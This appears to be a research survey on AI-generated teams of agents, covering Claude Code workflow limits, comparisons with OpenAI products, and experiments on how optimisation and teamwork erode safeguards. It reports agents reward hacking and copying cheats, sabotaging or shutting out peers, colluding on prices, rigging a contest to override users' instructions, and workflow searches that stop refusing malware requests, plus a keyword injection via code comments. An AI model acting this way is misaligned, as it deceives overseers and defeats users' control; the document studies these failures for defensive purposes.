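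| Items in one `pipeline` or `parallel` call | 4,096 | The runtime rejects a longer list |
| Ordinary subagents running at once | 20 | Starting another one fails; users can change the number |
| Layers of ordinary subagents | 3 below the main conversation | Subagents in the last layer can't start more; users can change the number |
| Ordinary subagents in a whole session | No limit | |
| Size guideline for workflows | Fewer than 10 agents (fewer than 5 on the Pro plan) | Advice to Claude |
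| Large-workflow warning | More than 25 agents, or 1.5 million projected tokens | A notice to the user; the run continues |

"Ordinary" subagents here are those that Claude starts directly instead of through a workflow. Subagents can't start workflows of their own.

Anthropic says the cap on simultaneous agents limits the load on the user's computer, and the cap of 1,000 protects against runaway loops. Neither cap is based on how many agents a person can follow. The cap of 1,000 applies to each run separately, so a request that Claude turns into three workflows in a row could start up to 3,000 agents.

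Below the caps, team size is only loosely limited. Claude Code sends the size guideline to Claude as advice, and a request that calls for a larger team overrides it. The refund team of 44 agents would exceed the default guideline and trigger the warning, but it would keep running. If the staff had chosen the "large" guideline, which is fewer than 50 agents, the warning threshold would also have risen to 50, and 44 agents would not have triggered it.

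A user can also write a budget such as "use 10k tokens" into the request. *A harness for every task* describes this as a cap, but the runtime's documented constraints don't include such a cap. A subscriber's usage limit can pause a run, but the run usually continues by itself once the limit resets.

A Claude Code user can ask for a workflow in plain words or by typing the keyword "ultracode". Before version 2.1.210, the keyword also worked in text the user hadn't typed, such as a comment on a proposed code change that another program had passed into the conversation. An outsider could, in principle, have started a workflow on someone else's account by posting such a comment. Claude Code now accepts the keyword only in prompts that a person types.

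Ultracode is also a setting that lets Claude decide when to create a team. With it on, Claude plans a workflow for each substantial task, and a single request may lead to one workflow to understand the code, another to change it and a third to check the change. The setting also removes the large-workflow warning and the limit of 20 ordinary subagents, and in auto mode even the first launch needs no approval. Anthropic reasons that anyone who turns on ultracode has already agreed to large runs. In manual mode, the launch prompt still appears each time.

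Employers can prevent this only by turning off workflows for the whole organisation, because no central setting blocks ultracode alone.

### When one agent is enough

Some jobs justify hundreds of agents. Anthropic showcases dynamic workflows with the rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. According to Anthropic, the programmer Jarred Sumner had a version of roughly 750,000 lines ready to merge eleven days after the first commit, and it passed 99.8% of the existing tests. The job suited a large team of agents unusually well because they could translate many files in parallel, with two reviewers on each, and the tests already existed.

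For more typical work, Anthropic advises caution. Its *Building multi-agent systems* reports that teams of agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Each agent needs its own copy of the background material, and the agents use more tokens on messages and summaries. The extra computation often makes a team slower than a single agent, even though its agents work in parallel. Some companies worked for months on elaborate teams, then found that a better prompt for a single agent worked just as well.

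Anthropic recommends giving work that depends on the same information to one agent. For example, the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already knows why it made its choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, separate agents planned, wrote, tested and reviewed software, and they used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Teams of agents consistently did better than a single agent when irrelevant material was crowding the single agent's context, when parts of a task could run in parallel, or when specialists with fewer tools made fewer mistakes.

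Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advised companies to consider merging existing subagents into one main agent. Many companies had copied their organisation chart, with a subagent for each department or type of problem. One had about a dozen specialist subagents behind a single customer service, which slowed replies and made the tone hard to keep consistent. In comparisons across several businesses, a single agent with "skills", which are instructions it loads when needed, frequently gave better answers than a team of subagents, often faster and at lower cost.

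These comparisons come from Anthropic's work with its own customers and concern lasting designs, not teams that a model writes for one task. Anthropic's advice to use fewer tokens still deserves some weight, because Anthropic sells them. The advice also fits the comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues, in which single-agent voting usually won.

*A harness for every task* tells users to consider whether a regular coding job really needs more computing, and notes that most such jobs don't need a panel of five reviewers. That advice is hard to reconcile with the ultracode setting, which plans a workflow for every substantial task and leaves Claude to decide how much computing the task needs. Models may not be good at this yet, judging by the needless delegation that Ke and colleagues observed.

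### How OpenAI's products compare

OpenAI's coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work, which runs on OpenAI's servers, can also start teams of subagents. In the process OpenAI describes, the main agent itself is the orchestrator, so the user has no program to read before the subagents start. The main agent can send the subagents further instructions as they work.

| | Claude Code workflows | Codex on the user's computer | ChatGPT Work |
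|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to create agents | The user, or Claude with ultracode on | The user, or written project or skill instructions | The user, or ChatGPT at its "Ultra" level |
| What the user can see before launch | Planned phases and the program, in some modes | No launch prompt described | No launch prompt described |
| What the user can see during the run | Each agent's instructions, recent tool calls and result | Each agent's thread, meaning its own conversation | Lists of running and finished agents, with details and results for the finished ones |
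| Limits on agents | 16 at once by default, 1,000 per run | A limit on open threads, which the user can set | None described |

Project instructions can lead Codex to create agents that the current user never asked for, and someone may have written those instructions months earlier. Codex can also manage other threads in a user's projects, but a user who wants a separate background thread has to ask for it explicitly, according to OpenAI's *Codex app features*.

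OpenAI publishes fewer numbers. If the user doesn't set a limit on open threads, Codex picks one, but OpenAI's guide doesn't state it. An earlier version of the guide included a sample configuration with at most six threads and a nesting depth of one. The list of settings no longer includes depth. OpenAI advises caution when several agents edit code at once, because their changes can conflict, and suggests starting with tasks that mostly involve reading.

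Codex handles permissions much as Claude Code does. Its subagents inherit the main conversation's sandbox and approval settings, and choices the user makes during the session override the defaults in a subagent's definition. Codex labels each approval request with the name of the thread it came from, and the user can open that thread before answering. If Codex can't show the request, the action fails and the parent agent receives the error.

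Opening a thread helps only if its contents are readable. Codex user ignatremizov reported in the bug report *Regression* that a June 2026 change encrypted messages between agents, which removed the readable record of the tasks they gave one another. This is a single report about one version, but it shows how much a user's view of a generated team depends on the maker's small technical decisions.

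Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic expects a person to review every new team before it starts. In Codex and ChatGPT Work, a user's request for help also counts as approval of whatever team the model puts together, and at the Ultra level the user doesn't have to request a team. Claude Code has a launch review, but it happens only once in the mode Anthropic recommends for workflows. The permission mode and the list of actions that need no approval usually matter most. People often choose these before the team exists, and sometimes before they know what the task will be.

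Claude Code's users can restore a stricter review. Once a workflow is running, the user can answer permission requests but can't give it other input, so Anthropic recommends a separate workflow for each stage that needs sign-off. The refund company could stay in manual mode and use one workflow to read the claims and return a list of decisions. Staff would compare the total with the $60,000 budget, check that all 1,200 decisions were there, and look into a sample of refusals, where they would soon notice the rule about receipts. A second workflow would then make the payments, so the agents that read the claims would never need a payment tool.

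## Does optimising a design for performance preserve its safeguards?

Suppose a search for better agents has found two designs. The first solves 80% of the practice tasks and refuses 90% of harmful requests. The second solves 83% and refuses only 10%. If the evaluation function counts only solved tasks, the search keeps the second design, even though nobody decided to give up the refusals.

A small change to the score would have reversed the choice. Let the score be the share of tasks solved plus w times the share of harmful requests refused. The first design then wins whenever

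0.80 + 0.90w > 0.83 + 0.10w

which means any w above 0.0375. In practice, w is often zero, as it was in Meta Agent Search. *ActiveSaddler* (2026), a method for improving the instructions and code around a model, still came without dedicated tests of misuse.

The argument shows only that a search can lose a safeguard. If refusals don't affect the score, the refusal rate could in principle rise as easily as fall, although a design that already refuses 99% of harmful requests has little room to improve. A steady decline is to be expected only if the safeguard lowers the score. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, treats this as the normal case and warns that losing 1% of safety compliance per round adds up to a loss of about 40% after 50 rounds. The arithmetic is right (0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.61), but the constant rate of loss is an assumption that only experiments can check.

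### A workflow search that removed most refusals

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with AFlow, which edits a workflow over many rounds and favours the versions that score well. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. The workflow began as a single step that writes an answer, and AFlow ran for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Accuracy on the validation problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%.

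The researchers then tested the original workflow and the best evolved one on the 160 requests in RedCode-Gen, which ask for eight kinds of malicious software. They repeated the test after adding a safety instruction to the evolved workflow.

| Workflow | Requests refused | Harmful requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, one step | 58 (36.3%) | 87 (54.4%) |
| After 20 rounds of search | 9 (5.6%) | 133 (83.1%) |
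| Evolved, with a safety instruction | 21 (13.1%) | 124 (77.5%) |

The evolved workflow writes three answers independently, and a final step selects one. Shao and colleagues found that this step could favour a more detailed answer over a safer one. In their example, it chose a draft that communicated with a command-and-control server (the machine from which an attacker directs infected computers) over one that only printed text to simulate this. Detail is probably a fair sign of a complete solution to an ordinary programming problem, but here favouring it led to more complete malware.

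Three drafts also give the model three chances to comply. If each draft refused 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the final step always selected code over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three drafts did, for 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of requests. This is close to the 5.6% in the experiment, though the match may be partly luck because drafts of the same request are not really independent. Still, the calculation shows how generating several drafts, an ordinary way to raise accuracy, can remove most refusals. The comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues showed that AFlow often arrives at this three-draft structure.

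The repair was a one-sentence instruction to the final step to avoid unsafe or harmful solutions, and it recovered 12 of the 49 lost refusals. A step that selects among drafts can return a refusal only if one of the drafts is a refusal, which may be one reason the instruction recovered so few. Shao and colleagues call the repair "patch-style" because a person has to notice the problem first and can't easily predict which steps a search will add.

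The experiment tested one evolved workflow on one model, which refused only about a third of the requests to begin with. The same model refused 46.3% in a different starting set-up, so the surrounding instructions and code alone can shift the rate by ten points, though the fall of 31 points is much larger. The researchers did not compare the evolved workflow with a three-draft workflow written by a person, so the experiment can't show that automatic search is any worse than an engineer who adds the same step by hand.

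### Do stronger models keep their safeguards?

A high initial refusal rate can fall sharply during optimisation. Shao and colleagues also let a coding agent built on the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B store strategies from three rounds of software repair. Its refusal rate on the same 160 requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it completed rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that when models retrained themselves, refusal rates of 96–99% dropped to 70–75% within 500 steps.

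The 2026 experiments closest to the AFlow one also change an agent's memory, skills or instructions instead of searching for a workflow. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful ones. All seven models complied more often on all three safety benchmarks. On a web-browsing test, compliance rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a follow-up, the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length, and the web-browsing rates stayed close to their original levels. The likely cause was therefore the content of the memories, which show an agent how to complete tasks but rarely when to stop.

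Newer models vary in how they respond. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested agents that store highly rated interactions and reuse them. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 40% to 100% in one domain, from 0% to 100% in a second and from 0% to 50% in a third, and stayed at 0% in the fourth. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0% in all four, but it did get worse in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, so this result is weak evidence about how it would behave on other tasks.

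Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, come closest to testing the missing-objective argument. They combined four agent products, including Claude Code and Codex, with methods that save successful procedures as reusable skills, making 21 combinations. They ran every agent on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, and gave it a mix of malicious and harmless tasks. Compared with agents that saved nothing, usefulness on the harmless tasks rose in 15 combinations, while harm on the malicious ones rose in 17. Ranking the methods by usefulness alone would not have revealed the increase in harm. In 15 combinations, a saved skill also led to harm in a later session that contained only harmless requests.

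*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-changing agents with unchanged copies, using three recent models: Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. The changed agents completed more tasks in all but one comparison, but they also committed safety failures that the copies avoided. The researchers' software had searched for tasks with this outcome, so the results show that such failures occur in newer models, but not how common they are.

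These experiments make the AFlow result more believable because the same thing happens with other models and other ways of improving an agent. They don't show how often a workflow search on a current model would remove refusals.

### Would reading the code have revealed the problem?

Hu and colleagues, who isolated and inspected the code their system generated, are more optimistic. They expect automatic design to make agents safer because explicit, interpretable workflows are easier to control and audit.

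The AFlow result is a difficult case for this view because the evolved workflow was readable. It asks for three answers and picks one. Shao and colleagues say it looks innocuous, and a careful reviewer would probably have approved it. The program specifies which model calls happen and in what order, but the refusals came from the model, so they could disappear without any code being removed. Isolation would not have helped either, because it keeps generated code from damaging the researchers' computers but does not affect whether a workflow writes malware when asked.

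Readable code did help once the test had shown the fall in refusals, because the researchers could trace the fall to the combining step and edit that step. They would have had no such step to edit if the change had been in a model's trained weights.

Another experiment by Shao and colleagues suggests how much a code review could catch. They gave 25 pairs of tasks to agents built on eight models. The first task in each pair was harmless and invited the agent to write a tool, for example one that unpacks archive files. The second called for a similar operation in a riskier setting, such as an archive that might overwrite system files. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the pairs. In 34.5% of pairs, the tool itself had a flaw, which a reviewer could have found in the code. In the other 31.0%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks, so even a perfect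 review of every tool would have missed almost half of the failures.

Software can do some of that reviewing. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes its own protective tools. The researchers found vulnerabilities in over 20% of the new tools. A separate auditing agent reduced the share of risky tools for programming tasks from 44.78% to 8.20% when the system ran on a DeepSeek model. A language model judged which tools were vulnerable, so these figures are less precise than they look, but they suggest that independent review works for flaws in the code itself.

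### Building safeguards into the search

One way to protect a safeguard is to restrict what the search can write. *MermaidFlow* (2025) generates workflows as diagrams before translating them into Python. Each step has a type, which determines what the step accepts and returns. A checker rejects diagrams with mismatched types, unconnected steps or invalid roles, and the software tries again. Over 90% of the resulting programs were valid, compared with about 50% for AFlow. With GPT-4o-mini, MermaidFlow averaged 80.75% accuracy on four mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 78.67% for AFlow using the same model.

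MermaidFlow calls its search "safety-constrained", but it uses "safety" to mean that a workflow is well formed. The search permits a step that combines several answers into one, so the three-draft workflow that stopped refusing harmful requests could have passed its checker. The benchmarks measured accuracy and did not test how the workflows respond to such requests.

The approach could still protect some safeguards, because the checker accepts custom rules. The refund company could add a rule that rejects any design that allows a large payment without an approval step. The search could then never drop that step, even if dropping it would raise the score. The rule would guarantee that the software requests approval for large payments, but not that the person approving them reviews them carefully. *FlowEvo* (Ren, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler check of this kind. The system turns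 successful workflows into reusable skills, and it doesn't run a skill directly if the code contains banned imports or calls. This check could miss a skill that writes malware as plain text, because the skill's code might contain no banned imports or calls.

Developers can also keep safeguards in a part of the system that the search cannot edit. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) lets an agent rewrite the code that runs it, and warns that such an agent may remove safety restrictions from that code. It therefore keeps its own safeguards, including isolated execution and limited network access, outside the editable code. This works well for spending limits and permissions, which software can enforce from outside. Refusals are harder to protect this way because they depend on how the workflow calls the model and uses its answers.

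For safeguards that depend on behaviour, the search needs a different score. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, adapted AFlow's method to look for designs with a high value of

q(normal run) + η · s(run under attack)

where q is the quality of the work, s is safety when an attacker controls part of the team, and η is the weight given to safety, which they set to 1. Language models rate both quality and safety from one to five. For each new design, an opposing agent tries 25 attacks, each of which replaces one team member's instructions with malicious ones. The meta-agent then studies the five most damaging attacks and revises the design.

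Nöther and colleagues compared this with the same search scoring only quality. In all six test environments, the designs from the two-part score were much safer under attack and lost little or no quality. Many of these designs required one agent to request each action, another to prepare it and a third to approve it. In a separate test with a fixed harmful goal, attacks on the travel-planning team succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 56% for a team with standard tool restrictions and filters. For the coding team, the figures were 25% and 47%.

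This is the most direct support for the missing-objective argument, because a search closely modelled on AFlow added approval steps once the score rewarded them. However, the score only measures safety when someone hijacks an agent, so a design that scores well could still comply when its own user asks for malware. The method also has to run every design both with and without attacks. Stronger protection can reduce quality too. When the researchers prepared the personal-assistant team for three hostile agents instead of one, safety rose from 4.0 to 4.2, but quality fell from 3.4 to 1.5.

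A weighted score also lets a large enough gain in quality outweigh a loss of safety. A constraint, such as a minimum refusal rate, prevents this. If the search in the opening example had to discard any design that refuses less than 85% of harmful requests, it would reject the second design no matter how many tasks that design solved. But a minimum refusal rate is not enough on its own, because an agent that refuses everything would pass. When Zhao and colleagues added records of refusals to their agents' memory, the agents did less harm but also turned down more harmless requests.

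A search for protective code can evidently improve safety without losing much performance if it also takes account of usefulness. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) builds separate protection for each combination of model and field of work. Across 15 such combinations, it reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 50.9% to 12.6% and lowered usefulness by 3.3 points. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) keeps only protective code that leaves the agent sufficiently useful. Code that it developed with GPT-4o-mini also worked on a newer Qwen model, where successful attacks fell from 32.1% to 0.9% and the agent's usefulness under attack rose slightly, from 60.9% to 63.4%.

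### Testing safety again after each change

A search that optimises a safety score may produce designs that pass only the tests used to compute that score, so it helps to keep a second set of safety tests that the search doesn't use. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends treating every automatic change to a design like a change to safety-critical software, with separate tests, rules that must always hold, a limited first release and a way to return to the previous version. The checklist by Shao and colleagues similarly calls for a safety test before any modified part goes live.

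Occasional tests may come too late to catch a sudden loss of safety. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds, and its safety held steady before collapsing at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it learned from this that refunds earn good ratings. Gradual losses are hard to separate from chance. With 160 test requests and a true refusal rate of 90%, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 2.4 percentage points. A real loss of one point per round would be too small to notice from one round to the next, but comparing the latest design with the original would make it obvious after 20 rounds.

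Mao and colleagues tested a system that repeatedly checks saved skills. One model marks unsafe passages in each new skill, and a second model may delete or narrow those passages but not add to them. The system also tracks what happens when agents reuse skills, and retires skills that repeatedly lead to harm. In later sessions with harmless requests, the rate of harmful results fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. Some repairs removed steps that the agent still needed, so a second version tries each repaired skill on harmless tasks before accepting it. That version reduced harm by 16.0 points and kept usefulness within 1.3 points of the unprotected system. The three-draft workflow has no unsafe passage to delete, so only a test of its behaviour would have caught the problem.

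All of these methods still relied on people to decide what counted as unsafe. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes it as an open question whether a system can stay safe through repeated changes if people have no input into its goals, feedback, updates or actions.

Full testing is practical for a search like the one by Shao and colleagues. Testing the new workflow on all 160 requests in each of 20 rounds takes 3,200 test requests, and the company can then use the winning design for as long as it likes. But if software writes a new team of agents for each afternoon's refunds, the company would have to test each team on 160 requests before that team could start work.

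## Can the behaviour of a generated team be predicted from tests of its members?

If testing a team's members were enough, there would be no need to test every new team. The refund company could thoroughly test one claim reader and one payment agent, then assume that agents that behave well alone will also behave well together. Much of today's safety testing relies on that assumption. AI companies publish their tests of new models in documents called system cards. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson counted only two kinds of multi-agent test in these documents by August 2026: basic tests of ability for Claude Opus 5, and a competition between simulated businesses.

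The assumption is harder to apply to a generated team, because the company may have only a model to test until the task arrives and the members are created. It then has to predict how the agents will behave from tests of the model, and use that prediction to predict how the team will behave.

One problem is that similar agents can share a mistake. Suppose each of 40 claim readers has a 5% chance of misunderstanding a new refund policy. On average, two of them will get it wrong. If their errors are independent, seven or more will get it wrong only about 3 times in 1,000. If they always err together, the company has no problem 95% of the time and 40 faulty readers the other 5%. A test of one reader gives the same 5% in both cases. For n agents with error rate p, the variance of the number of errors is

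np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors. Here the standard deviation is about 1.4 readers when ρ is 0 and 8.7 when ρ is 1. To estimate ρ, the company has to compare several agents on the same cases.

Agents can also influence one another. A test of a lone agent measures how often it misbehaves when it sees only its task. In a team, it may also see what other agents did and whether they faced consequences, which can change its behaviour considerably.

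A team's failure does not always count against the assumption that tests of its members predict its behaviour, because the same model might have failed alone. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, warns that people can wrongly attribute a team's failure to interaction between its agents. The most useful experiments therefore compare the same model alone and in a team.

### Similar agents make the same choices

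Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several cases in which agents made the same choices although they were free to choose differently. In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name. When each agent in a group had to build "something impressive", over half chose one of two kinds of program. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

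A duplicate name does little harm, but the same tendency did much more damage when agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A single agent that asked this often might well have got its job done without trouble, so a test with one agent could have missed the problem.

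Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on Claude. That is less reassuring for a generated team, where one orchestrator often gives 40 agents the same model and nearly the same instruction. A shared forum where agents agree on rules might help, though Anthropic says this depends on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. Anderson recommends using a different model for agents that monitor others, ideally one from a different family. The refund company could do the same for an agent that checks the readers' decisions, since a checker using the readers' model may misunderstand the policy in the same way.

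Similar behaviour can also remove competition that people rely on. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where each tried to maximise its own profit. When they could message each other privately, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

Other evidence is less consistent. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three sellers traded for ten rounds, and prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with a plain prompt. This happened in none of five runs when the prompt advised sellers to value long-term returns, and in three of five when a patient, profit-seeking persona was added. With five runs per prompt, these differences may be due to chance.

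### What agents did with conflicting orders

A team can also run into problems because its members' instructions conflict. Anthropic had noticed this in real use and designed an experiment based on it. It told three copies of one model to translate the same Python program, each into a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Each instruction was reasonable by itself, but at most one agent could carry out its instruction.

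The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Anthropic ran the four-hour experiment 120 times with each model. A run could end by force (one agent shut the others out), by passivity (all but one gave up), in a truce (all three agreed to a settlement), or unsettled.

| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most ended by force or never settled |
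| Claude Opus 4.8 | Most settled within two hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Most settled within two hours; some ended by force first and in a truce later |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce, in some cases after one agent had first won by force |

The 98% is a large improvement, but it measures only how the runs ended. Anthropic notes that the Mythos models often shut the other agents out before they made peace, and that more capable models can take forceful action faster. A company that checked only the final state would miss whatever happened in the first hour.

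A truce can also leave people out of the decision. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. In one, the agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The other two agents accepted the result and gave up their users' instructions. Two of the three users would have been disappointed either way, but the choice belonged to the users. Many other truces ended better, with the agents explaining the conflict and asking a person to step in.

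An orchestrator could easily give agents conflicting instructions by accident. It might instruct one payment agent to pay every approved claim today and another to hold all payments until the totals agree. Each agent would pass a test of its own instruction.

### How one accepted cheat spreads

The most detailed evidence on influence concerns reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and registered the design and analysis of each one in advance. (An agent that worked for three rounds counts three times.)

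Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Agents were told not to bypass the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that passed it.

GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, where they could read the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

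A low cheating rate for one agent does not make cheating unlikely in a team. If 16 agents each cheat independently 7% of the time, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%. Once the check has accepted that cheat and other agents have seen it, the 7% rate no longer predicts how often they will cheat.

33% of team members cheated even in the opening round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not given it. Being in a team made no visible difference by itself, but the harmless-looking sentence did, and in a generated team, software writes such sentences.

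The effect varied between models, as an experiment with different numbers of accepted cheats in the record shows:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Cheating spread in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, though, and the ranking of models may depend on the setting. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) paired ordinary agents with agents that had learned to cheat during training. Vaid points out that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in that study.

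#### Why a reviewer was not enough

Vaid tried the obvious remedy of reviewing code before accepting it. The reviewer, an agent that also ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated themselves.

Other agents seem to learn from an accepted cheat both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. They copied the same code much more often when it was labelled as accepted in the record, and adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But when a cheat is rejected, its working code stays visible in the record, and even a snippet with no author or label raised cheating by lone agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Deleting rejected cheats might therefore work better than marking them, but Vaid leaves this for future research.

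Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. If the cheat had no label yet, 20% of agents cheated after a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule. If the check had already accepted the cheat, 82% cheated after the same message. Repeating the warning also helped. In one experiment with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A note in the record instead of the chat had almost no effect.

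Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before anything is accepted. Both are practical for a generated team because the software around the agents can enforce them whichever agents are on the team.

#### Larger networks and new tasks

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents worked honestly. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the final rate was 12% instead of 30%.

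These figures come from the first of two problems. On the second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task. Contagion may not explain all the cheating on the first problem. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none cheated when the record was empty.

Agents could carry the habit of cheating to new work. When the same conversation continued, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat in their first problem's record cheated on the next problem, even though its record was empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the 70% rate fell to 39%. This is one reason to prefer short-lived teams, provided that the next team doesn't inherit the old conversation or record.

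Every task in the experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and about 80% of the agents ran on one model. The results show that influence can overturn the result of a test on a lone agent, but they don't show how often a first cheat would occur among the refund company's claim readers, or whether other kinds of misconduct spread in the same way.

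A real incident also suggests that misbehaviour can spread between agents, though it is weaker evidence than the experiments. During a security test in 2026, agents built by OpenAI attacked another company's systems, and one of them reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing it. But Anderson cautions that these agents had probably started to misbehave before they found each other, and that OpenAI had switched off monitoring and reduced the models' refusals for the test.

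### Dividing a task can lose its limits

Agents can behave worse in a team even when they see no misconduct. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built on the same model. In ten tasks, the agents had to write a business proposal for a situation modelled on a real enforcement case, such as a bank that wanted higher profits from loans. In the other two, they had to write software in which the business goal conflicted with honesty or safety, such as a cheap policy for treating patients with suspected sepsis.

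With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on its developer's published principles. People who didn't know which proposals came from teams rated the ethics of 74 proposals on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams. Single agents refused more often, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the gap in the automatic scores.

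Patterns in the run records may explain this. When a manager agent split up the work, limits it didn't write into a subtask tended to be lost. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while those that only searched the web or projected revenue did not. When an agent did object, the other agents often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. Changing the team's structure made little difference across 90 sampled organisations.

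With a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the proposals and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. But it stayed at 0.14 on the other software task, a news recommender that could gain views by promoting false stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed no consistent gap, although GPT-4.1 already scored low when it worked alone. Shen and colleagues therefore claim only that good behaviour doesn't carry over to a team by default, which their results support.

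Huang and colleagues found larger changes in small experiments with older models. GPT-4o asked for clarification when it received an ambiguous travel or trading request directly. When it worked in a pipeline of agents, it never asked in any of four scenarios, and it booked trips or placed orders based on guesses. The pipeline gave each agent a role and an output to produce, so the role instructions, rather than the other agents, may have caused the change. The cause matters less than the result for the refund company, because a generated reader would also have a role and an output to produce, and so might guess when it is unsure about card statements.

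Another of their pipelines produced a treatment plan for a patient. One agent recommended the correct plan and a "senior clinician" agent recommended a wrong one. With the same model throughout, the final plan was wrong in 0 of 10 runs when later agents received no hint about seniority, and in 10 of 10 when their instructions described the clinician as highly experienced, even though those instructions also mentioned that authorities can be wrong. Not every feared behaviour appeared. Two agents with a reason to pass a secret number past a monitor failed to do so in each of ten runs.

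#### Rules that apply to the whole team

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested newer models on rules that no agent can keep by looking only at its own part of the work. In one simulated company, five service agents could each give a customer compensation up to a personal limit, and a lower total applied to the company as a whole. The agents exceeded that total in 47 of 60 runs. In a second workflow, a specialist agent answered requests passed on by another agent, and information reached someone who had no right to it in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could have asked what the person was allowed to see, but never did. In a third, the team sent a contract to a reviewer without access to the necessary policy in 149 of 240 runs.

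All ten models tested in that workflow produced each of these failures. Picking a safe model was also hard, because the ranking changed with the kind of failure. Across five kinds, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A good result in one team test is therefore a fairly weak predictor of the result in another.

### When teams do better

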